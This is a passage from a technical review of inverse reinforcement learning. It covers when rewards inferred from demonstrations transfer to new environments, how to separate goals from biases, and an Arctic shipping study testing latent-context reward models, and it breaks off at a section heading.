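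Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, construct an extreme example with two places, one worth 1 per step and the other worth 0. In the first environment, the person's actions have no effect on where she goes, so her behaviour doesn't show which place she prefers. In the second, one action slightly changes the odds of where she goes. The pair of environments passes the rank test, but the demonstrators in both are also almost optimal under a reward with the opposite sign, which would mean they dislike the good place.

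The reversed reward gives badly wrong predictions in a third environment, where she can choose whether to stay in the good place. It predicts that she would leave on 64% of occasions, but someone with the true reward would leave on only 34%.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no rank test with an angle. Each environment leaves certain changes to the reward invisible, and the angle measures how far apart the two sets of invisible changes are, ignoring constants. If each demonstrator is within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, they prove that the loss in any new environment is at most

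ε̂ / (C sin²(θ/2)),

where θ is the angle and C depends on the problem. When the angle is small, halving it makes the bound about four times as large. The theorem requires that the demonstrators share a reward, that they take every action with some probability, and that they visit every state.

They also prove that a reward learned in one environment works in others that are similar enough. This gives some support for reusing a reward after a small change, such as a short road closure.

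The guarantees are weak in practice because C can be tiny. For soft-optimal demonstrators with four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, one factor in the bound is 4¹², or about 17 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour stress that this is a worst case. In their tests on a small grid, they used 1,000 to 1,000,000 demonstrations from each of two agents, one in a north wind and one in an east wind. Stronger winds made the two environments more different, and the learned rewards worked better under a south wind, as the theory predicts.

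### When the demonstrators want different things

If the demonstrators in different environments have different rewards, combining their behaviour can produce a reward that none of them has. Suppose the first commuter prefers the bridge by 2 points and travels before the road swap, while the second prefers the ferry by 2 points and travels after the swap. Both turn left 88% of the time. A researcher who assumes they share a reward gets x + y = 2 and x − y = 2, and concludes that both commuters like turning left and neither cares how they cross the river. This reward fits the data perfectly and is the only solution, but it is wrong about both people. It predicts that the first commuter would still turn left 88% of the time after the swap, when she would do so only 12% of the time.

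The mismatch is more likely to show in larger problems. With 100 places and four moves, two environments give 400 equations for 200 unknown values, and two people with different rewards will usually produce equations that contradict each other. Cao and colleagues say that no consistent reward exists in this case. With real data, though, sampling error normally causes some contradiction, and an algorithm that maximises likelihood will return a compromise without warning. A contradiction could also mean that the assumed formula for how people choose is wrong.

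A safer design is to watch the same person in several environments. Rolland and colleagues note that one person whose environment changes over time is enough, as long as the reward stays the same and the person adapts to each change. A commuter who drives to work before and after a toll increase meets these conditions if she adapts to the new toll and her tastes don't change.

When people's rewards share a part, each person's data can need less variation. In the model with one personal number u, the gap between the two routes at a $4 toll is 2u, so trips at that toll alone are enough to estimate u. The four shared constants still have to be estimated from the trips of people who faced different tolls. If those constants are wrong, everyone's forecasts will be wrong at other tolls.

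*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines demonstrators who differ in how far they fall short of the optimum. The method assumes that they all have the same goal, and the researcher has to know each one's shortfall in advance. Each demonstrator rules out some rewards, and the method keeps the set that nobody has ruled out. More demonstrators can only shrink this set. But if they actually have different goals, the set could exclude every demonstrator's true reward.

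### Choosing where to watch

If a researcher can control the environment, a few demonstrations in well-chosen environments may reveal more about the reward than thousands in the same one. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) gives the example of a maze with three goals. In a fixed maze, the demonstrator always walks to the nearest goal, so the researcher doesn't learn about the other two. Moving the walls to make another goal the nearest lets the researcher learn about that one too.

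The method keeps a set of plausible rewards, as in Bayesian IRL. For each possible environment, it finds the policy with the smallest average loss across those rewards, then picks the environment where that loss is largest. This is meant to find environments where the remaining uncertainty about the reward would lead to bad decisions.

Suppose the plausible weights for a commuter are the hurried pair (0.2, 0.25) and the money-blind pair (0.133, 0). An $8 toll would help to tell them apart, because they predict that the commuter will take route A at different rates. But route A is better under both pairs, so a planner would pick the right route without knowing which pair is correct. At a $20 toll, route B is better under the hurried weights and route A is still better under the money-blind weights, so a planner using environment design would choose the $20 toll.

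Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose environments by how much they would reveal about the reward. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect demonstrations in each available environment in turn, until the estimate of the reward is reliable.
2. For each environment, calculate the information gain. It is large if behaviour there depends strongly on parts of the reward that the earlier demonstrations left uncertain.
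3. Collect the next demonstrations in the environment with the largest gain.
4. Fit the reward to all the demonstrations again and return to step 2.

After thousands of hurried trips at the $4 toll, the value of 15 w_t − 4 w_c is well known, and the remaining uncertainty is about one other combination of the weights. A trip at a $20 toll gives about 200 times as much information about that combination as a trip at a $5 toll. A trip at a $40 toll gives only about nine times as much as one at $5, because hardly anyone would take route A.

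Villin and colleagues prove that, once the first step is complete, the worst loss across the available environments is at most proportional to 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the number of rounds of demonstrations. This rate doesn't depend on how many environments are available, although the length of the first step does. For an environment outside the set, there is an additional error that more demonstrations can't reduce, from any part of the reward that matters there but doesn't affect behaviour in any of the available environments.

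The researchers tested the method on random problems with 20 states, using 100 demonstrations from ten training environments. The table shows the worst loss over 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100; lower is better. The training environments in the "evenly varied" sets all differed from one another by about the same amount, while the "unevenly varied" sets mixed similar environments with unusual ones.

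| How the researchers chose environments | Evenly varied | Unevenly varied |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Information gain after taking each in turn | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each in turn throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One fixed environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In the evenly varied sets of environments, taking each environment in turn did nearly as well as choosing carefully, so most of the benefit came from using more than one. Careful choice mattered more when the environments varied unevenly. With only one environment, the learned reward did worse than behavioural cloning, which shows that an ambiguous reward may be of little use in other environments.

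The largest saving was in a set of 100 mazes. A version of the method that skips the first step and uses information gain from the start needed only 20 demonstrations to match the result of 100 collected by taking the mazes in turn. The proof requires the first step, so it does not cover this version. The full method caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

The method often chose mazes in which the demonstrator couldn't reach any goal. In an open maze like this, a soft-optimal demonstrator wanders evenly, which reveals that all the reachable cells are equally good. Environment design tends to avoid such mazes because no plan does worse than another in them. Real people might give up or get annoyed in an impossible maze, so their behaviour there would probably be less informative than that of simulated demonstrators.

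Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is linear in known features, that a single expert acts optimally for it, and that they know how consistently the expert picks better actions. All their demonstrations are simulated, in environments small enough to solve exactly. A robotics laboratory could meet some of these conditions by moving objects around and asking one skilled operator to repeat a task. A city can't easily change the toll for each commuter. If each recorded trip came from a different person, differences between people could again look like a response to the toll.

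### Averaging over what remains possible

Researchers often have to choose a policy for one environment using only old records of behaviour from another. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) sort the methods for doing this into three groups. Most IRL methods pick one of the rewards that fit the behaviour, though it may be the wrong one. Cautious methods choose the policy with the smallest loss under the worst possible reward, which can be too conservative and hard to compute. The third group minimises the average loss over the rewards that fit.

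Lazzati and Metelli take the third approach. They compute the average, or centroid, of a limited part of the set of rewards that fit the behaviour, then use it to plan in the new environment. They derive a formula for the centroid, so the algorithm doesn't have to sample thousands of rewards.

The set is infinite, so it needs a limit, and the choice of limit affects the answer. For the commuters with 15 w_t = 4 w_c, suppose w_c lies between 0 and 1. The centroid then has w_c = 0.5, which gives a forecast that 82% will take route A at a $1 toll. If the upper limit is 2, the centroid has w_c = 1 and the forecast is 95%. The best route is the same in both cases, so the choice of limit matters less here to a planner than to someone forecasting traffic.

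A common assumption, before seeing any demonstrations, is that each reward is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli show that this favours some policies over others. For example, suppose one turn leads to a single road and the other leads to a junction with two roads. If the three roads have independent rewards from the same range, each has a one-in-three chance of being the best. The turn towards the junction therefore has a two-in-three chance of being right, simply because it leads to more roads. Lazzati and Metelli change the limits on the rewards so that every policy the demonstrator might follow is equally likely in advance.

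This rule is reasonable when the researcher knows nothing about the demonstrator. But researchers who study commuters know, for example, that hardly anyone likes paying tolls, and a prior that uses such knowledge should give better forecasts.

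## Telling different goals from different skill and error

To work out a commuter's weights, a researcher has to assume a choice rule, which describes how the commuter's goals lead to her actions. Most IRL methods assume the soft-optimal policy, with the same amount of randomness for everyone. If people choose by different rules, those differences appear under these methods as differences in goals.

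Suppose β measures how consistently someone picks the better option, so that

P(A) = sigmoid(β(15 w_t − 4 w_c)).

Two commuters have the same hurried weights, (0.2, 0.25), but the first has β = 1 and the second has β = 0.5. At the $4 toll, the first takes route A 88% of the time and the second 73%. A model that assumes β = 1 for both fits the second commuter's choices exactly with weights of (0.1, 0.125), as if she cared half as much about both time and money. Observing more tolls wouldn't reveal the mistake, because behaviour depends only on β times the weights. The mistake is harmless when planning for her alone, since the ratio of the weights still implies that her time is worth $48 an hour. But if a shared car takes the route with the highest estimated total reward for its passengers, her preferences count half as much as the first commuter's.

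Habits can distort the ratio too. Suppose a thrifty commuter takes route A out of habit on half of all days and chooses normally on the rest. She takes route A on 56% of days at a $4 toll and 50% at an $8 toll. A soft-optimal model fits both figures with weights of (0.031, 0.058). These weights imply that she would pay $33 to save an hour, but she would really pay about $7. At a $20 toll, they predict 33%, but her habit keeps the true figure at 50%. A flexible reward function could still fit all three figures if it made her indifferent to toll increases above $8.

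### Why simplicity doesn't settle the question

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that behaviour alone cannot separate goals from irrationality. They call the choice rule a planner, p, which takes a reward function R and returns a policy. A pair (p, R) fits if p(R) is the observed policy. Any reward function can be part of a fitting pair, because a planner could ignore it and return the observed policy.

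For example, a commuter who takes route A 88% of the time might have the hurried weights and usually choose the route they rate better, or have the opposite weights, (−0.2, −0.25), and usually choose the route they rate worse. Reversing both the weights and the tendency to choose the better route leaves the forecast unchanged at every toll and on every map, so observing her in more environments can't distinguish the two explanations.

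One might hope that the true explanation is at least simpler than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward, and argue as follows:

1. A short program can compute the policy from any fitting pair by giving the reward to the planner. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
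2. A short program can also turn the policy into an absurd pair, such as a planner that ignores rewards together with a reward of zero. Another absurd pair gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else.
3. These absurd pairs are therefore almost as simple as any fitting pair can be.
4. The true pair is probably more complicated, because it has to describe the person's biases in detail.

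The argument assumes that the researcher already knows the person's whole policy and environment, and that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. The fourth step is only a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that human biases are intricate and that people disagree about what is rational. Their result about opposite rewards doesn't depend on this step. Reversing both the planner and the reward makes the program only slightly longer, so a researcher can't use simplicity to distinguish what someone wants from its opposite.

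Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people routinely judge one another's preferences and mistakes, and often agree, so people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. A few such assumptions might be enough for a machine to make these judgments too. For commuters, assuming that people dislike paying tolls rules out the opposite weights.

It doesn't rule out the mistake about the thrifty commuter with a habit. To rule that out, a researcher needs a short list of plausible choice rules and data that distinguish them, such as trips at a $20 toll. The impossibility result assumes that any planner is possible, so observing people in varied environments becomes useful again once the list is short.

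Sometimes the researcher also needs information about a person's beliefs. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win and think that her cards are better, or she may want Bob to win and infer from his confidence that his cards are better. The researcher could tell which is true by seeing how she plays when she knows Bob's cards, assuming that she then acts sensibly.

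### Learning how someone plans

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data using a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate the steps of value iteration. Training can adjust the network to match a demonstrator's biases. The researchers can then hold the network fixed and use backpropagation to find a reward that would produce the observed behaviour.

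They tested two versions, both of which assume that a demonstrator plans the same way on every task. The first trains the planner on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then infers the rewards of 1,000 others. The second has no known rewards, so it assumes demonstrators are close to optimal. It trains the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

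The demonstrators were programs moving through mazes of 14 × 14 cells. One planned perfectly, and five had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence about where their moves would take them. Another six were noisy versions of these. The score is the share of the maximum possible reward that a perfect planner collects when it uses the inferred reward function. The table averages the published scores over each set of six demonstrators.

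| Model of the demonstrator | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network trained with the rewards, starting near optimal | 87% | 86% |
| Network trained with the rewards, starting at random | 3% | 3% |
| Network that assumes optimal choices | 87% | 47% |
| Network that assumes noisy choices | 75% | 85% |
| Exact planner that assumes optimal choices | 96% | 48% |

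Shah and colleagues concluded that learning demonstrators' biases helped, but not enough to make up for the accuracy lost by replacing an exact planner with a neural network. They based this on the perfect demonstrator, for which the exact planner scored 98% and the two learned planners 87% and 88%. But across all twelve demonstrators, the exact planner averaged 72%, compared with 90% and 86% for the learned ones. The exact planner did well on demonstrators with biases it didn't model, as long as their behaviour wasn't noisy. An exact planner that allowed for the right amount of noise might have done best, but the published results don't include one.

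Prediction accuracy is a poor test of the inferred reward. In mazes with the same rewards but different walls, the network that started at random predicted 72% of the perfect demonstrator's moves, compared with 62% and 64% for the two successful versions. But its inferred rewards were almost useless. Its planner and reward were each wrong but predicted well together, which is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

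This study is now mainly of historical interest, and all its demonstrators were simulated. More recent work still uses tasks with known rewards. Supervised Reward Inference, for example, learns to predict rewards directly from behaviour, without a planner. Schwarzer and colleagues list studies from 2018 to 2023 in which people performed tasks with known rewards so that researchers could estimate how noisy their choices were or what they believed about the environment.

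A researcher could do the same with commuters by having them play a game for points. If a commuter picks an option worth two more points 73% of the time, her β is 0.5. If she also takes route A 73% of the time, the gap between the routes is then 2, not 1. This works only if she is equally consistent in the game and on the road. It also requires a point to be worth the same to everyone, which is itself an assumption about what people want.

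### What a wrong choice rule does to the reward

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to describe exactly which errors each standard choice rule can tolerate. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, Skalse and Abate showed that a wrong rule almost always leads to a wrong reward. The noisy-choice formula based on Q*, which Bayesian IRL uses, is a partial exception, because with enough data it still identifies the best actions if the person takes them more often than any others.

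This can be enough for planning in the same environment, but not for predicting behaviour in a new one. Suppose a hurried commuter always intends to take the better route but misses her turn on 12% of days. Route A is better for her at both a $4 and an $8 toll, so she takes it 88% of the time at each. A soft-optimal model fits this behaviour with the weights (0.133, 0), which ignore money, and correctly identifies the better route at both tolls. But at a $20 toll, where route B is better, the model still predicts that she will take route A 88% of the time, when the true figure is 12%.

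*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) examines whether a small error in the choice rule causes only a small error in the reward. One of the two kinds of error it covers is a small change in the observed policy, which can change the inferred reward a great deal when behaviour is almost certain. If a commuter takes route A 99% of the time, the soft-optimal formula gives a reward gap of 4.6 between the routes, and at 99.9% the gap rises to 6.9.

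The other is a wrong setting in the choice rule, such as a wrong discount factor. Suppose an impatient commuter values a reward one step away at half its size. She prefers a bridge to a ferry by 2 points, but she has to choose one step before reaching either, so she turns towards the bridge 73% of the time. Fitting a model without discounting to her choices would give a preference for the bridge of only 1 point.

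Schwarzer and colleagues also cite a 2023 result by Hong and colleagues that, for continuous actions such as steering angles, even an arbitrarily small error in the choice rule can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the reward. This is a worst case, so it doesn't mean that small errors usually have such effects.

### When mistakes reveal preferences

Irrational behaviour can also help a researcher who understands it. If a commuter always took the better route, her trips at the $4 toll would show only that she prefers route A. If her choices are soft-optimal, her 88% rate of choosing route A also shows how strongly she prefers it.

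In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied this in simulation by changing one part of the value calculation at a time, such as by making agents overestimate the chance of good outcomes or look only a few steps ahead. They compared eight kinds of irrationality with perfect planning in small random problems with 64 possible rewards. With enough data and the correct choice rule, seven of the eight made the reward easier to infer at some strength. Many other strengths made it harder, so the result doesn't mean that irrational people are generally easier to understand.

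They also simulated a driver merging between two cars. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their reward. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged. With four possible rewards, the model gave the true one an average probability (geometric mean) of 25% for the seven-step drivers, no better than guessing, and 50% for the three-step drivers.

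However, the benefit depends on knowing the choice rule. When Chan and colleagues treated biased agents as merely noisy, the inferred rewards could be worse than a guess made before seeing any behaviour. In one example, a short-sighted agent goes to a small nearby reward because it can't see a larger one farther away. If we assume the agent is noisy but far-sighted, we infer that the distant reward can't be much larger. In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still worked much better than assuming noise.

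Chan and colleagues, like Shah and colleagues, used only simulated demonstrators. They explain that testing on people would be difficult because nobody knows people's true rewards, and each person has several biases at once.

### Differences in attention

More recent work models particular biases in more detail. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, infer which objects a driver tends to notice or overlook. Their model assumes that drivers notice a set of objects C at the start of a trip, then plan as if nothing else were there. The probability of noticing a particular set is proportional to

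exp(V(C) − |C| + Σ_i λ_i n_i(C)),

where V(C) is the average reward the resulting plan really earns, |C| is the number of objects noticed, and n_i(C) is the number of objects of type i among them. The weights λ_i describe the driver's attention. Fitting them means finding the values that make the recorded trips most likely, averaged over every set of objects the driver might have noticed.

Suppose noticing a patch of ice would earn a driver 8 more points. Paying attention takes away 1 point, so the net gain is 7, and a driver with no bias almost always notices the ice. A bias of λ = −10 for ice lowers the total to −3, and the driver then notices it only 5% of the time.

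Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with random attention weights in a simple driving game and recorded 125 trips by each. The method recovered the weights for ice and traffic cones well, but those for parked cars less well. A driver who hits a parked car loses 100 points and the trip ends, so noticing one can be worthwhile whatever the driver's bias, in which case behaviour reveals little about that bias.

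They also tested whether IRL could imitate a driver who tended to overlook ice. They gave it the true reward and let it adjust the amount of noise, the discount factor and a bonus for driving on ice between cones. The resulting policy was too noisy, sometimes failed to reach the goal, and mostly used one of two icy patches that the real driver had used about equally. Cao and colleagues' formula implies that a much less restricted reward, with a separate number for every state and action, could match how often the driver makes each move from each place. It would fit much better but be even more misleading, because it would represent the driver's inattention as a liking for ice.

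The last experiment used ten traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. A trained driving policy controlled one car, and the researchers hid some of the other vehicles from it to imitate inattention. They simulated 215 drivers with different biases, such as a tendency to notice vehicles coming towards them. The method recovered these biases reliably from 80 trips of nine seconds each, or 12 minutes of driving.

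The researchers inferred biases only for simulated drivers, although the other vehicles followed recorded human routes. The method also has the opposite weakness to IRL because it assumes that the reward is known. A driver who sees the cones but doesn't mind hitting them would look like one who hasn't noticed them. Banerjee and colleagues leave inferring rewards and attention together to future work.

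### Limiting how bad the mistakes can be

The method of Kim and colleagues, which keeps every reward that no demonstrator has ruled out, doesn't need a choice rule. A reward r stays in the set if

max_π J_r(π) − J_r(π_k) ≤ ε_k

for each demonstrator k. Here J_r(π) is the average discounted reward of policy π, π_k is the demonstrator's policy, and ε_k is the largest shortfall the researcher allows.

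A hurried commuter who takes route B, the worse route for her, on 12% of days loses 2 points each time, so her average shortfall is 0.24. Under thrifty weights, the same behaviour would have an average shortfall of 1.76. A limit of 0.5 therefore excludes the thrifty weights, and we don't need to assume anything about why she sometimes takes route B. But the limit has to be right, because 0.5 would also exclude the true weights of the less consistent hurried commuter, who takes route B on 27% of days and has an average shortfall of 0.54.

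The remaining set always includes a reward that treats every action equally, since every action is then optimal. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the reward under which the demonstrators most outperform a poor baseline policy. They also fix the reward's scale by requiring its values to be non-negative and add up to one. Otherwise, shrinking the reward would make any mistake look small.

They proved that demonstrators who are each far from optimal can together reveal the right rewards if they cover enough of the environment. They tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that moved an agent elsewhere. In one test, each demonstrator could use only one portal, different for each, and planned as if the other portals didn't exist. They measured error as how far the truly best policy fell short under the inferred reward. With one demonstrator, the error was 0.389 for the new method and 0.564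 for a maximum-entropy method. With 20 demonstrators, it fell to 0.043 for the new method but only to 0.550 for maximum entropy.

When each new demonstrator knew more portals than the last, and the twentieth knew them all, the errors with 20 demonstrators were 0.002 and 0.330. In both tests, the maximum-entropy method treated ignorance of the portals as random noise, with the same β for everyone. The results therefore show how much a wrong choice rule can increase the error, but not how well a method that modelled each demonstrator's knowledge would have done.

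Kim and colleagues also trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to judge solutions to arithmetic problems. Five demonstrators could each use only one of five tools, such as addition or division. With all five demonstrators, the model preferred the correct solution to one with at most one error 75% of the time. The maximum-entropy version averaged 32% over different numbers of demonstrators, which is worse than choosing at random.

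The method requires all demonstrators to have the same goal, as these did. If one commuter is hurried, another is thrifty, and both have a limit of 0.5, the method keeps only rewards under which the two routes are almost equally good, and those rewards describe neither commuter. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning unknown limits by starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance. But raising the limits far enough to keep both commuters' true weights would treat a difference in goals as a lack of skill.

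## Whether differences between demonstrators need a hidden variable

Suppose half of a town's commuters always drive before nine o'clock and the other half always drive later. Everyone is hurried before nine and thrifty afterwards, so at the $4 toll the early group takes route A 88% of the time and the late group 12%. A linear shared reward can't use the hour, so it scores −0.69 nats per decision. A model that infers a latent context from three of a commuter's earlier trips can reach −0.41, because those trips usually show which group the commuter belongs to. A researcher who compared only these two models would conclude that the town has hidden types, and that recognising them lets a model assign 32% more probability to people's actual choices.

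But all the relevant variables in this town can be observed. A shared nonlinear reward with the hour as an input scores −0.37, the best possible result, without seeing any earlier trips. It beats the model that infers a latent context from three earlier trips, because those trips are sometimes misleading.

Most latent-context models are neural networks, so they differ from a linear shared reward in two ways. They can represent more complicated rewards, and they can give different people different rewards. Including a nonlinear shared reward in the comparison separates these effects. Comparing it with the linear reward shows how much the extra capacity helps, and comparing it with the latent-context model shows how much it helps to model differences between people.

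### The Arctic shipping study

Vaidheeswaran and colleagues built their study of Arctic ships, a preprint from August 2026, around this comparison. The 3,186 voyages by 202 ships took place between July and October in the years 2016 to 2024. The researchers divided the sea into hexagonal cells about 7 km wide. At each step, a ship stays where it is or moves to one of up to six neighbouring cells. The three main models were:

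- a linear shared reward, fitted by maximum causal entropy;
- a nonlinear shared reward, learned with a version of AIRL;
- a nonlinear reward with a latent context of eight numbers, which a recurrent network infers from three of the ship's voyages, as in PEMIRL.

The two nonlinear models had the same basic architecture, optimiser and training budget, and were trained on the same 1,000 voyages. None of the 41 test ships appeared in the training data. The table shows how each step changed the geometric mean probability assigned to the ships' actual moves, first weighting every decision equally and then every ship equally.

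| Change of model | Decisions equal | Ships equal |
|---|---|---|
| Linear to nonlinear | +30.3% | +50.9% |
| Nonlinear to nonlinear with context | −12.0% | −16.5% |
| Linear to nonlinear with context | +14.7% | +26.0% |

The latent context made predictions worse (middle row), although the comparison that researchers usually make (last row) would have suggested that it improved them. The three models ranked in the same order on later months, with each ship's context taken from its earliest voyages, and without the 37 voyages that reached the 512-step limit.

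### How the ranking depends on the measure

Vaidheeswaran and colleagues also tested several other models. The table gives the log-likelihood in nats per decision, with every decision weighted equally. It also gives the share of voyages on which a new policy trained on the fixed reward reached its destination. An LSTM is a type of recurrent network.

| Model | Log-likelihood | New policy arrives |
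|---|---|---|
| Random choice among available moves | −1.90 | 9% |
| Linear shared reward | −1.76 | 17.5% |
| Nonlinear reward with context | −1.62 | 59% |
| Nonlinear shared reward | −1.49 | 59% |
| AIRL with its original formula | −1.43 | 81% |
| GAIL | −1.38 | 62% |
| Original PEMIRL code | −1.29 | 35% |
| Behavioural cloning | −1.26 | no reward |
| Transformer | −0.93 | no reward |
| LSTM | −0.82 | no reward |

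The linear reward predicts single moves worst, but its routes are the closest to the real ones. When the researchers planned routes for all three main models with the same soft value iteration, the Hausdorff distance from the real routes was 46 km for the linear reward, 947 km for the nonlinear shared reward and 1,030 km with context. However, the linear model's routes were on average only 77% as long as the real ones. In the six plotted examples, they followed the right corridor but never reached the destination.

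The linear reward also did badly when a new policy trained on it. The policy at first reached its destination on 38.5% of voyages, but this fell to 17.5% as the policy learned to stay in high-reward areas, which earned more than arriving. The nonlinear rewards didn't have this problem, and adding context made no difference to them. The best result, 81%, came from the part of the original AIRL formula that depends only on the state.

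GAIL's 62% shows that we can learn little about preferences from this test. In theory, a fully trained GAIL discriminator contains no reward, yet its output trained a new policy as well as the nonlinear rewards did. A signal that only pushes ships towards their destination may be enough to produce this result.

The original PEMIRL code predicted moves better than either of the main nonlinear models, but this isn't good evidence for latent context. Its training objective also rewards direct copying of the demonstrations, and it scored close to behavioural cloning. Its transfer result was 35%, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points between training runs. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues conclude that implementation choices affected every measure more than the latent context did.

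The behavioural cloning score supports the same conclusion. Without a context or any history, cloning gave the actual moves 26% more probability than the nonlinear shared reward did. That gap is larger than the loss from adding context, so the difference between the two nonlinear rewards is fairly small, and both models were still some way from the best possible fit.

### Evidence that routes and ice explain the variety

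The ships behaved differently. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues measured each voyage's straightness, sharpness of turns, average speed, variation in speed, and time spent nearly stationary. The ship's identity accounted for 33% of the variance in these measures, its size class for 8.5%, and whether it was a cargo ship or a tanker for less than 1%.

The ships differed most in speed. For the 123 ships with at least five voyages, the researchers divided the variance between ships by the variance within each ship's voyages. The ratio was 2.47 for average speed, 0.38 for turning and 0.14 for straightness. Over all five measures, the ratio was 0.83, but it rose to 2.45 when they grouped voyages by origin and destination instead of by ship.

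To separate the effect of the ship from that of the route, they used 330 voyages on 82 routes and subtracted each route's average from its voyages. The ratio for ships fell from 3.66 to 0.44 for speed, and from 1.03 to 0.23 overall. They conclude that ships look different mainly because their routes differ. Ice also slows ships down, which supports the same explanation. The shared reward already has location and ice among its inputs, so it doesn't need the ship's identity as well.

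But subtracting a route's average can also remove real differences between ships. If all the hurried commuters live north of a river and all the thrifty ones live south of it, subtracting each neighbourhood's average makes the two groups look the same, even if they behave differently because their goals differ. The Arctic routes in this test averaged four voyages each, and if a single ship made all the voyages on a route, the subtraction would leave no average difference to attribute to that ship. The test also used only about a tenth of the voyages.

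Ships can behave differently even when the ratio is below 1. The ratio for turning is 0.38, so differences between ships make up 28% of the total variance, although some of this is due to chance.

Changing the latent context alone altered the reward 60% as much as changing the state and action did, so the reward depended on it. But a linear function of the context explained 63% of the variance in the ships' recorded attributes. The context therefore largely repeated information that the shared reward already had.

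The obvious test was therefore to hide the nine recorded attributes and see whether the context made up for them. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues registered only this analysis in advance. Without the attributes, and with every ship counting equally, the shared reward scored −1.38 and the context model −1.57, so context still didn't help.

However, the shared reward scored slightly better without the attributes than with them (−1.44). The attributes apparently didn't help it predict new ships, and may have helped the network memorise the ships in the training data. Hiding them therefore left little useful information for the context to recover. A harder test for the shared reward would hide something that varies between ships and clearly affects their routes.

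### A test to run before adding context

Vaidheeswaran and colleagues turn this analysis into a diagnostic for other datasets:

1. Measure how much demonstrators differ, and in which kinds of behaviour.
2. Remove the differences that recorded circumstances explain, such as the route or the weather, and measure again.
3. If large differences remain, try a latent context. If they mostly disappear, start with a nonlinear shared reward.
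4. If you do train a latent context, check whether it affects the reward and whether it contains anything that the recorded features don't.

The first two steps take little work because they need no reward model. They can also show that the problem is badly posed. In this study, ships differed most in speed, but the models predict only direction. A captain who always sails slowly and one who always sails fast can make the same moves on the map. Information about who sails fast in the latent context could therefore hardly have helped to predict these moves, though the researchers acknowledge that it might help a model that predicts speed.

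The diagnostic needs more testing. The researchers developed the analysis behind it after the main experiments, so it explains a result they already had. They also never applied it to real data in which context was known to help.

### Whether the method could have found a hidden preference

Failing to find hidden preferences is weak evidence that none exist if the method would have missed them. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues simulated ships with hidden styles to test whether the method would detect them. In one experiment, half of the ships preferred northern corridors and half preferred southern ones. In another, the two groups tended to move in different compass directions.

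The table compares the results with those for real ships. The middle column shows how much a model could gain by knowing each ship's true style. The last column shows the effect of adding a latent context to the nonlinear shared reward. Both are in nats per decision.

| Data | Possible gain | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated ships with no hidden styles | none | −0.09 |
| Simulated ships with strong corridor preferences | 0.03 | −0.10 |
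| Simulated ships with directional habits | 0.13 | −0.12 |
| Real Arctic ships | unknown | −0.13 |
| Real ships in the Gulf of St. Lawrence | unknown | −0.14 |

In the simulations, adding context worsened predictions by about 0.1 nats whether or not the ships had different styles. The drop in performance on the real ships is therefore roughly what this method would produce in either case. When the styles were directional habits, the researchers could infer each ship's style from its context no better than chance. The simulations were small, with one training run and ten test ships each, but they seriously weaken the conclusion that Arctic ships have no hidden preferences worth modelling.

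The changes that the researchers made to keep training stable may be part of the problem. They gave a weight of only 0.01 to the information term, which is meant to stop the model from ignoring the context. Raising the weight to 0.1 improved the score on directional habits by about 0.06 nats, but the model still did worse than the shared reward. Equal training budgets may also favour the simpler model, which is how Liu and Zhang explained PEMIRL's poor results in their own tests.

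The corridor experiment does support part of the argument. When preferences were strongest, the two hidden styles accounted for 32% of the variance in behaviour. But a model that knew the true styles would have given the actual moves only about 3% more probability, because most moves are the same whichever corridor a ship prefers. Demonstrators can therefore differ a lot over a whole journey even when a latent context would only slightly improve the prediction of each step.

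Vaidheeswaran and colleagues trained new models on 3,223 voyages in the Gulf of St. Lawrence. The nonlinear shared reward came first there too, but this doesn't test whether a reward learned in the Arctic works elsewhere. Replacing the linear reward with a nonlinear one raised the probability of the actual moves by 8.5%, compared with 30.3% in the Arctic. The researchers attribute the smaller gain to the absence of ice, but the gulf usually has some ice in winter, and the data cover all of 2024. The gulf models also had no weather or ice data, so the network had fewer inputs to combine.

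### Observed and unobserved differences in economics

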